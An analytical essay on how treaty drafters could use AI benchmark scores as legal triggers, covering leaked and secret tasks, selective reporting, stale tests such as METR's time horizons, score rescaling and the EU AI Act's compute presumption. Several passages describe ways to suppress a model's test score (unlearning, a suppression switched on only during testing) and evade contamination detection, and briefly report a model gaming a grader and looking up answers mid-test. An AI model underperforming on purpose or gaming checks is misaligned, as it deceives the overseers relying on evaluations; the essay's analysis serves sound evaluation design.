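These results mean that some recent progress on leaderboards is less impressive than it looks. A treaty drafter should also worry about the older models that hadn't practised, because some of them went from guessing to scoring well above chance after training that used very little computing power compared with the original run. Their first scores greatly understated what someone else could get out of them. Whether practice causes a false alarm therefore depends on what it taught. A score of 58 is misleading if practice only made the model better at capture-the-flag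 puzzles, but it is the right figure if a criminal could repeat the practice and use the model in real attacks.

### Choosing which result to report

On Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that Singh and colleagues studied, users see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Some developers could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

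To see how much this helps, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so luck could explain the differences, but a developer that can choose the higher score benefits from luck as well. (Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

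Under a restrictive trigger, a developer would keep the lowest score. Suppose it makes 27 versions of a model, each with a true ability of 55 per cent and a 13 per cent chance of scoring below 50. If the results were independent, at least one version would score below 50 about 98 per cent of the time. The real figure would be lower, because versions of the same model tend to fail the same tasks, but the developer could still release whichever version scored below 50 by chance.

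Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every result and limit the number of versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. A treaty could copy both rules. It could also pool the results of closely related versions, so that a developer couldn't keep submitting new ones until one passed.

Developers can also choose which tests to report, unless a clause names the test. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model appeared to be about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected. CAISI used a set of tests that it had fixed in advance and put the model about eight months behind.

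### Lowering one score and little else

The studies of leaks, practice and leaderboards all concern inflated scores. The best evidence that a developer could lower a score comes from work on unlearning, in which researchers try to make models safer by removing dangerous knowledge. A developer could use the same methods to keep a model's score below a treaty's threshold.

Researchers can already lower a model's score on one test while leaving its general knowledge nearly unchanged. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that does this by changing the model's internal signals while it runs. The method lowered a small model's score on a quiz about hazardous cyber knowledge from 43.1 to 26.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.9 to 58.1.

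This doesn't show whether the cyber knowledge was gone or only out of reach. Other experiments suggest that it often remains within reach:

- *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that the methods that seemed most successful at first lost the most when researchers retrained the models. Two versions of one model regained about 27 and 28 points after scoring close to chance.
- In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), none of the well-known methods tested could prevent retraining on about 1,000 biology questions from undoing the removal. The researchers let scores rise to 60 per cent, above the original model's 51, so some of the gain may have been new learning.
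- *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) finds that training on biology material can restore cyber knowledge as well. Biology texts don't teach anyone to hack, so the cyber knowledge was presumably still there.
- *REBEL* (2026) recovers supposedly deleted knowledge by searching for the right prompts, without retraining the model at all.

A higher score after retraining isn't always proof of hidden knowledge. In the TRIAGE experiments, one method had damaged a model so badly that it did poorly on everything. Retraining raised its score on the hazardous-knowledge quiz by 17 points, but its general score also rose, from 26 to 55 per cent, so the retraining was mostly repairing the damage.

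These experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show that a developer could suppress a leading model's performance on a 100-task hacking test. The password-locked models described earlier are closer to that case because researchers hid programming ability in them. Together, these results make it plausible that such a test could miss hacking ability a developer had suppressed, but they don't establish how likely that is.

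A low score after unlearning isn't necessarily cheating either. If only the developer can run and retrain the model, and customers can't recover the skill with clever prompts, the suppression works as a safeguard and the model's score of 42 may be fair. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, so an agency should retrain it before testing if the developer plans to publish them.

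### Secret tasks

The obvious remedy for leaks is to keep the tasks secret. CAISI does this with PortBench, a test in which models rewrite software tools in a different programming language. These are some of its results, alongside those for the public SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (secret) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
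| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public test and 36 on the secret one. Contamination could explain part of the difference, but the tests also measure different skills. Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on the public test and trails it by 17 points on PortBench, so Chinese developers training on public tasks doesn't fully explain these gaps.

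A test can be secret from the public while a developer has a copy. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch withheld from the public, apart from a few samples. OpenAI had paid for the first 300 problems and owned them. It could read all of them and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch was holding back. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. OpenAI could train on the answers to raise its score on a leaderboard. If a high score triggered restrictions, even the problems without solutions would be useful, because a developer doesn't need the right answer to train a model to fail.

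Running a secret test on a developer's servers also exposes the tasks to that developer. CAISI tested the Chinese models on its own servers because their weights were public, but it reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. On Chatbot Arena, developers that run their own models can collect every question users ask those models. A treaty agency would have to rely on the developer not to keep its 100 tasks, unless it could run the model on computers the developer didn't control.

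Keeping the test questions secret doesn't stop a developer from suppressing a whole skill. The method that lowered the cyber quiz score used a collection of texts on the subject, so a developer could use it without seeing the questions. A model trained to fail at capture-the-flag tasks in general would fail secret ones too.

Secrecy also does not prevent a model from tricking the grading program. CAISI keeps a partly private version of CVE-Bench, in which a model has to exploit a known software flaw. On one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the grading program accepted the result because the server had stopped responding. CAISI found cases like this by using an AI tool to search its test records and having people confirm the results.

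### What secrecy costs

States can't check a test they aren't allowed to see. If the treaty had used PortBench, the Chinese government would have to accept an American agency's finding about a Chinese model based on a few lines describing the test. In May 2026 CAISI said it planned to publish a fuller description, but its July report still gave only a short one. Even if the test were fair, the Chinese government couldn't confirm that and would have an obvious motive to doubt it.

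Publishing a test also helps people find its mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because it had the tasks and the grading programs. If 30 of the treaty's secret tasks were impossible to solve, dangerous models could score below the threshold for years before anyone outside the agency discovered the flaw.

Member states could each write some of the tasks, so that no government knew the whole test. But a government could pass its tasks to a developer at home, which could train its model to fail them. If five governments each wrote 20 tasks, a model able to solve 60 per cent of the test would score 48 per cent this way. If ten governments each wrote 10, it would score 54 per cent, still above the line. The agency could also leave out the tasks written by the developer's own government, but models from different countries would then take slightly different tests.

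Another compromise is to keep the tasks secret until the test is over and then publish them, so that other governments could look for mistakes and challenge the result. The agency could show that it hadn't changed the tasks by publishing a digital fingerprint of them before the test. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. But published tasks can't be used again, so the agency would need new ones.

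### Fresh tasks

New tasks can't be in the training data of a model that already exists. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers removed a wrong answer from each multiple-choice question and asked the models to fill it in. Nobody can work out the exact wording of a wrong answer from the question, so a correct guess suggests the model has seen that answer before. All three models guessed correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks.

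New tasks also have no published solutions for a model to look up. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a public hacking task by finding the answer online during the test, and one in which o3 did. A model can do this even if the task wasn't in its training data, because people publish their solutions after hacking competitions.

But good tasks are hard to write quickly. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 per cent of the newer test's tasks were broken too. Some grading programs rejected correct answers and others accepted incomplete ones. To find this out, OpenAI ran an automated search, which flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and then had five engineers review each flagged task.

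An agency that tested ten models a year on 100 new tasks each would have to write 1,000 tasks a year and check them all more carefully than those in SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro were checked. It could reduce the work by giving the same tasks to several models at once. It would also have to show that solving 50 of this year's tasks was as hard as solving 50 of last year's.

### The same preparation for every model

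Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose training every model on the same relevant material before comparing them. They designed this to remove an unfair advantage, but the unlearning experiments suggest that it would also help against suppression. If a developer had lowered a model's score from 60 to 42, training on similar tasks might restore much of the loss. It would also raise the score of a model that had never trained on such tasks, so the score would better reflect what an attacker could get the model to do.

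This doesn't fix leaks, because a model that has memorised 30 answers can still reproduce them after more training. Drafters would also have to set the line using prepared models. If preparation typically added 10 points, a line of 50 based on unprepared models would cause many false alarms.

The agency would need access to the weights and enough practice material that developers hadn't already used. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to prepare models without a separate training set, by using one example from the benchmark and then having them practice on the remaining questions. Rankings on related benchmarks became more consistent, as they did with ordinary preparation. But rankings compare models with each other, and a treaty trigger depends on whether a model has crossed a fixed line.

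### Auditing the training data

Inspectors could instead look for the test in a developer's training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a careful check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The last step matters because a search for matching text can miss paraphrased test items or training data derived from a benchmark, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out. A leading developer would have to show inspectors all of its training data, which are vastly larger than 1,535 tasks. The inspectors would also need a copy of the secret test, which they could leak.

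Without the data, they could look for signs of contamination in the model itself, but a developer can hide these. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained a model on half the questions from six tests. This raised its average score by about 9 points compared with clean training, and some of the ten detection methods could detect the contamination. After further training on clean material, every method did worse, although the model kept an advantage of about 5 points. When they contaminated advanced reasoning models with worked solutions as the final step of training, most methods did little better than guessing.

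Inspectors who audit for contamination are looking for the wrong thing if the developer wants a low score. They would have to look for training that taught the model to fail, which might not resemble the test tasks. They might find no such training, because the method that lowered the cyber quiz score left the model's weights unchanged. A developer could switch it on for the test and off for customers. To catch that, inspectors would have to examine the software that runs the model and check that customers get the version the agency tested.

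## Replacing a test that has gone stale

Suppose that when the invented treaty comes into force, the ten best models score between 20 and 55 on its 100 cyber tasks. Two score above the threshold of 50, so inspectors can give those two their full attention. Three years later, the test is saturated: every new model scores above 90, including small ones that run on a laptop. The treaty keeps all these models off the market, whether harmless or dangerous, and inspectors can't use the scores to decide which ones deserve their time.

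Saturation alone doesn't make a threshold wrong. If the test was valid, saturation may just mean that models have solved the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). If danger begins at a score of 50, a trigger that fires for every model is right, however inconvenient. But 50 was partly a guess and partly a compromise. Once every model scores far above it, the scores can't help governments find a better threshold. Developers will press governments hard for one, because a duty that falls on every new model comes close to a ban on new models.

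### Three ways to go stale

A test that has become too easy is simple to spot because the scores bunch at the top, but a test can also go stale while its scores still look normal.

The tasks may stop resembling the danger. If criminals moved from breaking into servers to impersonating employees on the phone, the 100 tasks might still separate models, with scores spread between 20 and 80, but those scores would be poor evidence about the attacks people faced. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has faced a version of this problem. It wants to know how close AI is to automating AI research, and its older tasks were mostly software jobs that a program can grade. In November 2026 it added tasks that need judgement, including one that asked models to design new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026)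 reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The older tasks had evidently left out something research requires.

A test may also go stale because the world's defences change while the test does not. If hospitals and banks use AI to find and fix their own flaws first, a model that scores 60 in 2029 could be less dangerous than one that scored 45 in 2026. A model with the same score could also become more dangerous over time if companies come to rely on a lot of hastily written software that nobody has checked.

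How to fix a stale test depends on why it went stale. If the tasks are too easy, testers need harder ones and can try to convert the old threshold to the new tasks. If the tasks no longer match the danger, the old threshold has lost its meaning, and drafters have to set a new one from fresh evidence. If defences have changed, the test may be fine and only the threshold has to change. A clause that provides only for harder tasks won't help in the last two cases.

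### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is probably the best-documented case of a test going stale, partly because METR has been so open about it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds in 50% of attempts.

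METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then averages the successful times, using a geometric mean. The model gets six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results, which amounts to this:

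> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^slope)

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the chance is one half. The slope is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would complete a one-hour task 80 per cent of the time and a 16-hour task 20 per cent of the time. (The horizon isn't how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.)

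Measuring in hours is attractive for a treaty because hours, unlike a score out of 100, have no maximum. A threshold set at a ten-hour horizon could in principle last forever if somebody kept adding longer tasks, but METR couldn't add them fast enough.

In March 2025, a leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. By January 2026 the leader was Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR enlarged its suite that month from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR called the new suite "nearly saturated". Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean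 it," wrote METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Bello puts at about 17 hours, and warned, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

The problem comes from how METR fits its curve. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length. METR had none longer than 30 hours, and had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest. When a model solves most of the long tasks, there is little data to show where its success rate falls, so the estimate depends heavily on how an analyst draws the curve. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that other reasonable curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent. If a treaty had set its threshold at ten hours, Opus 4.6 would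 have crossed it with a horizon of 12 hours, but a 35 per cent cut would put the model at 7.8, so two statisticians could disagree in good faith about whether the treaty duty had begun.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times were much more stable, changing by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of where a particular model stands, which is what a fixed threshold depends on.

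A drafter would also have to name the task suite, because a time horizon of "ten hours" means little without it. In a January 2026 note, METR reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks.

METR published its next suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The new suite can measure longer tasks, but with less certainty, and its human times are mostly estimates. Faisal also reports that the investor Ramez Naam compared METR's chart with Google's and OpenAI's own data on real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the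 companies' data gave horizons of about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while figures extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher.

A replacement test may not use the same unit as the old one. In the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one contributor expects that the time horizon will eventually stop being worth maintaining in its original form, and that many of the likely replacements wouldn't use human hours. A treaty threshold set in hours would then refer to a quantity that nobody measured any more.

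### Test lifetimes and treaty timetables

Other tests have worn out at a similar pace.

| Test | Early state | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Published in 2024 | OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026 |
| AI Security Institute's expert cyber tasks | No successes before April 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time about a year later |
| AI Security Institute's 32-step attack | No completions before 2026 | Two models completed it in April 2026 |
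| METR's first suite | March 2025, with a leading model at 50 minutes | METR replaced it in January 2026 |
| METR's second suite | January 2026, with the best model at about five hours | METR warned in May that readings above 16 hours were unreliable |

A treaty's trigger score can become outdated while the test is still useful. The best model already scores 73 on the expert cyber tasks, well above a trigger of 50, but the tasks can still be used to measure differences between models.

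Newer tests aren't necessarily less saturated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. The rate was 54.5 per cent for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9 per cent for those less than two years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

Treaties can take years to negotiate and amend. Governments spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they finished in 1992 and brought into force in 1997. States adopted the Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in December 2012, and it took effect on the last day of 2020. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which covers refrigerant gases, took only a little over two years to take effect. Faisal reports that METR's horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about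 160-fold in the time the Kigali Amendment took.

Some treaties have faster procedures for technical lists. In November 2019, a year after states made the first proposal, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to their list of controlled chemicals. The change took effect the following June. Horizons would still more than triple between the decision and the date it took effect. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten limits on gases that the treaty already covers without each country ratifying the change, and the new limits normally take effect after six months. The invented treaty would need a similar procedure for Annex A, which contains the tasks, and a replacement test would still have to exist before members could vote on it.

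### Carrying the old line to a new test

If the old tasks were merely too easy, the agency can run the same models on both tests and map one scale to the other. Suppose one reference model scores 40 on the old test and 22 on the new, harder one, and another scores 60 and 38. The old line of 50 is halfway between 40 and 60, so the new line goes halfway between 22 and 38, at 30. In general:

> new line = lower new score + (old line − lower old score) × (gap between new scores ÷ gap between old scores)

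A different pair of reference models can put the new line in a different place. Suppose one model scores 45 on the old test and 20 on the new, and the other scores 65 and 44. The old line, 50, is a quarter of the way from 45 to 65, so the new line goes a quarter of the way from 20 to 44, at 26. A model that scores 28 on the new test is then bound if the agency used this second pair and free if it used the first, even though nobody has cheated or changed their mind about how much danger to accept.

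Using more reference models helps. The best straight line through all four puts the new limit at 28.6, so the model that scored 28 falls just below it. With only two reference models and a new test of 100 independent tasks, chance alone gives the limit a standard deviation of about 3 points, which is enough to explain the difference between 26 and 30. But models also have different strengths, and those differences don't average out if the reference models all come from one developer.

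METR's change of suite in January 2026 shows how unevenly real models can move. These are horizons in minutes for some of the models that METR estimated on both suites:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (one version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

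METR kept 155 of its 170 old tasks, though it revised some of them. Suppose a treaty had set its threshold at two hours on the old suite. With o3 and GPT-5 as the reference models, the formula converts that to 176 minutes on the new suite. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, it gives 131 minutes. A model that scored 150 minutes on the new suite would be bound only if the agency had used the two Claude models, so the treaty has to settle in advance who chooses the reference models.

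The change would also have affected a clause about the speed of progress, since the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also switched the software that runs the tests, and found that two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on the old software. A treaty agency would do well to copy METR's check and run some models on every combination of old and new tasks and software, so that it can tell which change affected the scores.

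The reference models also have to be available. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had old scores, partly because developers had withdrawn some of them. An agency would need working copies of its reference models, or a right to use them after their developers retire them. Retesting them should take far less time than amending the treaty. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

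No formula can sensibly convert scores between some pairs of tests, because the tests measure different skills. On CAISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Mythos Preview at capture-the-flag but lower at attacking a browser engine. If those two were the reference models, a higher score on one test would translate into a lower score on the other.

### Joining many tests into one scale

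Item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers, makes fuller use of the results. It gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, both on the same scale. In the simplest version:

> chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and a model whose ability is one unit higher solves it about 73 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. Analysts can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models took overlapping sets of tests to link their results.

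*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch fixes the index's units by defining Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as 130 and GPT-5's as 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026), much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix 0 and 100 on the Celsius scale. A treaty threshold on an index like this could remain usable after any one benchmark saturates, because Epoch can keep adding harder ones.

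The drawback is that the scores of all models except those two can change when new results arrive. The forum proposal to act at 205 points looks especially vulnerable to such changes, since 205 is 55 points above GPT-5, nearly three times the distance between the two fixed models. Economists who build similar scales have found ways to limit these changes. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the price of AI services, estimates the scale from a set of anchor benchmarks and then holds those estimates fixed, so that recent benchmarks with few results can't distort it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats a revised benchmark as a new test if more than half of the models' scores change and the median change is at least one percentage point. An agency could use a similar rule to decide when an "update" to Annex A is really a replacement.

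Two reasonable scales still won't agree completely. *Messier* (2026) built a scale from existing public results and compared its ranking of 74 models with Epoch's. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is reassuring for anyone following the general trend, but a model close to a treaty line could easily be above it on one scale and below it on the other.

The theory does not settle the worked example either. Replacing the straight line with an S-shaped curve of this kind lowers the two candidate thresholds from 30 to 29 and from 26 to 25, so the model at 28 is still free under one and bound under the other.

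Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the deeper objection that no scale of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. METR's horizons are a good example. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated them without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

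This objection is a limited problem when the reference models score just above and just below the old line, because the relationship between old and new scores can't curve much over such a short range. It is a serious problem if the agency waits until the old test is saturated and its reference models score 95 and 97, because their results won't show which new score should replace the old 50. The agency has to run the new test while it still has access to models that score near the line.

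### Expiry dates, reserve tests and defaults

Drafters can force a test's replacement by giving it an expiry date, but the right date is hard to guess. METR's first suite lasted ten months, and its second became unreliable for the leading models in just over three, so a one-year term would have been too long for both. Forecasts are an unreliable guide to the right term. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by November it was about a working week.

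An expiry condition adapts better. A test could expire once models from three developers had scored above 90, or once the margin of error for the leading model exceeded a stated width. METR's 16-hour warning is somewhat similar. Developers whose models are already bound might train toward the test to make it expire, though requiring three developers makes that harder. Scores also don't reflect changes in defences or in criminals' methods, so the treaty would need a regular review as well, perhaps once a year.

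Expiry is only useful if a successor is ready. Members could prepare two or three harder tests at the start and agree on a line for each before anyone knew whose model would reach it first. But today's models might solve almost none of a much harder test. If the reference models score 0 and 2 on it, members cannot convert a line of 50 on the old test into a line on the new one. Each reserve test therefore has to overlap in difficulty with the one before it, hard enough to stay useful for longer but easy enough that current models solve a fair number of its tasks. Conversion errors also build up with each replacement. If each conversion adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the total after three has a standard deviation of about 5 points. Reserve tests can also leak before they are used, or turn out to measure an outdated danger.

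If the reserves run out, some rule has to apply until members agree on a new test. If the duty lapsed in the meantime, any state that wanted to be rid of it would only have to block the replacement. Keeping the old test and threshold in force is simple, and tolerable for a few months, but when the test is saturated, the duty applies to nearly every new model.

A stricter default would apply the duty to every model trained with more than a stated amount of compute. This rule is crude, but it would give governments with leading developers a strong reason to help produce a valid test. It would also give governments whose developers are far behind a reason to stall, since delay would hold back their rivals. The default should therefore probably be milder than the full duty. Requiring an inspection before release, without a ban, would maintain some oversight of new models and reduce what both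 groups could gain from delay.

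## Deciding what a crossed, disputed or missing score does

In the invented clause, a model that solves 50 tasks stays off the market. The drafters could attach almost any other consequence to the same score. A wrong result does more damage when more depends on it, so their choice determines how good the test has to be.

### From a halt to a meeting

A duty is worth triggering if the harm it would probably prevent outweighs the cost of a false alarm. The break-even point is:

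> minimum chance that the model is dangerous = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + harm that a correct alarm prevents)

A test that is too crude to trigger one duty can be good enough to trigger another. In an invented example, halting a safe model costs $5 billion and halting a dangerous one prevents $20 billion of damage. A halt is then worthwhile only if the model is at least 20 per cent likely to be dangerous. A review that costs $20 million and prevents half the damage is worthwhile if that probability is at least 0.2 per cent.

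The strictest effect is an automatic halt, which requires the developer to stop training the model, withhold it or withdraw it. A false alarm can cost the developer billions and send its customers to a rival, and after one or two false alarms its government might leave the treaty. If the test misses a dangerous model, that model reaches the market with what looks like official clearance. A halt therefore needs a test that seldom errs in either direction. American state lawmakers have backed away from the idea. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that a California bill vetoed in 2024 contained a "kill switch" provision to shut models down completely, and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York has one. Officials can still act without a score. On 12 June 2026, the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked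 non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

Automatic safeguards let the model stay on sale if its developer guards the weights more closely, screens users or blocks dangerous requests. A false alarm costs money and annoys legitimate users, such as security researchers whose questions the filters block, but the developer can remove the filters later. A miss leaves a dangerous model with ordinary protection. A fair number of false alarms is acceptable here, so the line can be lower than for a halt. Safeguards do little once a developer has published the weights, because anyone with a copy can remove the filters.

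Under a rebuttable presumption, the agency treats a model above the line as dangerous until its developer shows otherwise. The developer of a safe model that scored above the line, at 58, has good reason to correct the mistake, while the developer of a dangerous model that scored below it, at 44, has no reason to report it. The system can therefore tolerate many false alarms but few misses, so drafters should set the line low, let developers contest the result, and provide someone to judge their arguments.

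A compulsory review only obliges the developer to open the model to inspectors. A false alarm wastes the inspectors' time, which matters if an agency can do ten reviews a year and the test triggers thirty, while a miss leaves the model uninspected. Even this duty is contentious. According to CSIS, legislators in New York and California removed mandatory outside evaluation from their AI safety bills before passing them, though Illinois kept it. A federal order of June 2026 gave the government access to models before release only if the company volunteered.

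The mildest effect a score can have is to trigger a meeting of states, as in the Finland–Norway appeal. A false alarm then does little harm, so a rough test is good enough. A missed alarm is easy to repair if any member can ask for a meeting without a score. But a correct alarm may achieve nothing, since the model stays on sale while ministers talk. If every new model triggers a meeting, governments will presumably start sending junior officials.

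### The European Union's presumption

The European Union's AI Act uses a presumption based on training compute instead of a test score. Under the Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" on the market has extra duties to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators can establish with benchmarks and other tools. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives this rule as it stood on 27 July 2026, after a wider reform of the Act left it unchanged.

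According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notice, the provider can argue that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines require the provider to base this argument on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the Commission rejects the argument as too weak, the duties apply. A poor benchmark result might therefore help a provider avoid duties that a large training run had triggered.

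The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in an annex to the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), the training data and the compute. The annex also covers benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. A small model that was unusually good at hacking could come under the rules this way. The compute line thus sorts most models with little effort, and officials handle exceptions in both directions.

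Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty about systemic risk into law instead of resolving it. That is a fair description, since the Act sets no pass mark on any benchmark. A presumption is useful under this uncertainty because a number can trigger the duties while experts still disagree about what it means.

Crossing the 10²⁵ threshold doesn't halt anything automatically, because officials have to decide to use each of the Commission's powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Officials started with a mild step, sending formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's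 first requests for information*.

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ line, and add benchmarks and indicators, through a delegated act. This is a regulation that it adopts by itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where member governments sit, objects within three months (or six, if either asks for longer). Few treaty bodies could move that quickly, yet the line hasn't moved:

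- In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that the line was already seen as outdated and that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their companies.
- In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the line among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).
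- In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably cross the line within months, and that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.
- The text of 27 July still contained the original number.

A drafter who gives an agency the power to update a line should therefore also set a deadline for the update and specify which way the line should move. In the Act, the direction follows from the definition of high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the line has to rise as those models improve. The site artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that the accompanying code of practice assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but estimates suggest that hundreds of models will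 cross the line within a few years. In a treaty about danger, the compute line would instead have to fall as algorithms improved.

### Combining several tests

Suppose a test misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of safe ones. Such a test is a poor trigger for a halt, so drafters might combine it with other tests of the same ability. The table assumes that every test has these error rates, that the tests' errors are independent, and that one model in ten is dangerous.

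| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models caught | Share of caught models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 10% | 47% |
| Either of two suffices | 4% | 19% | 36% |
| Both of two must agree | 36% | 1% | 88% |
| Two of three must agree | 10% | 3% | 78% |

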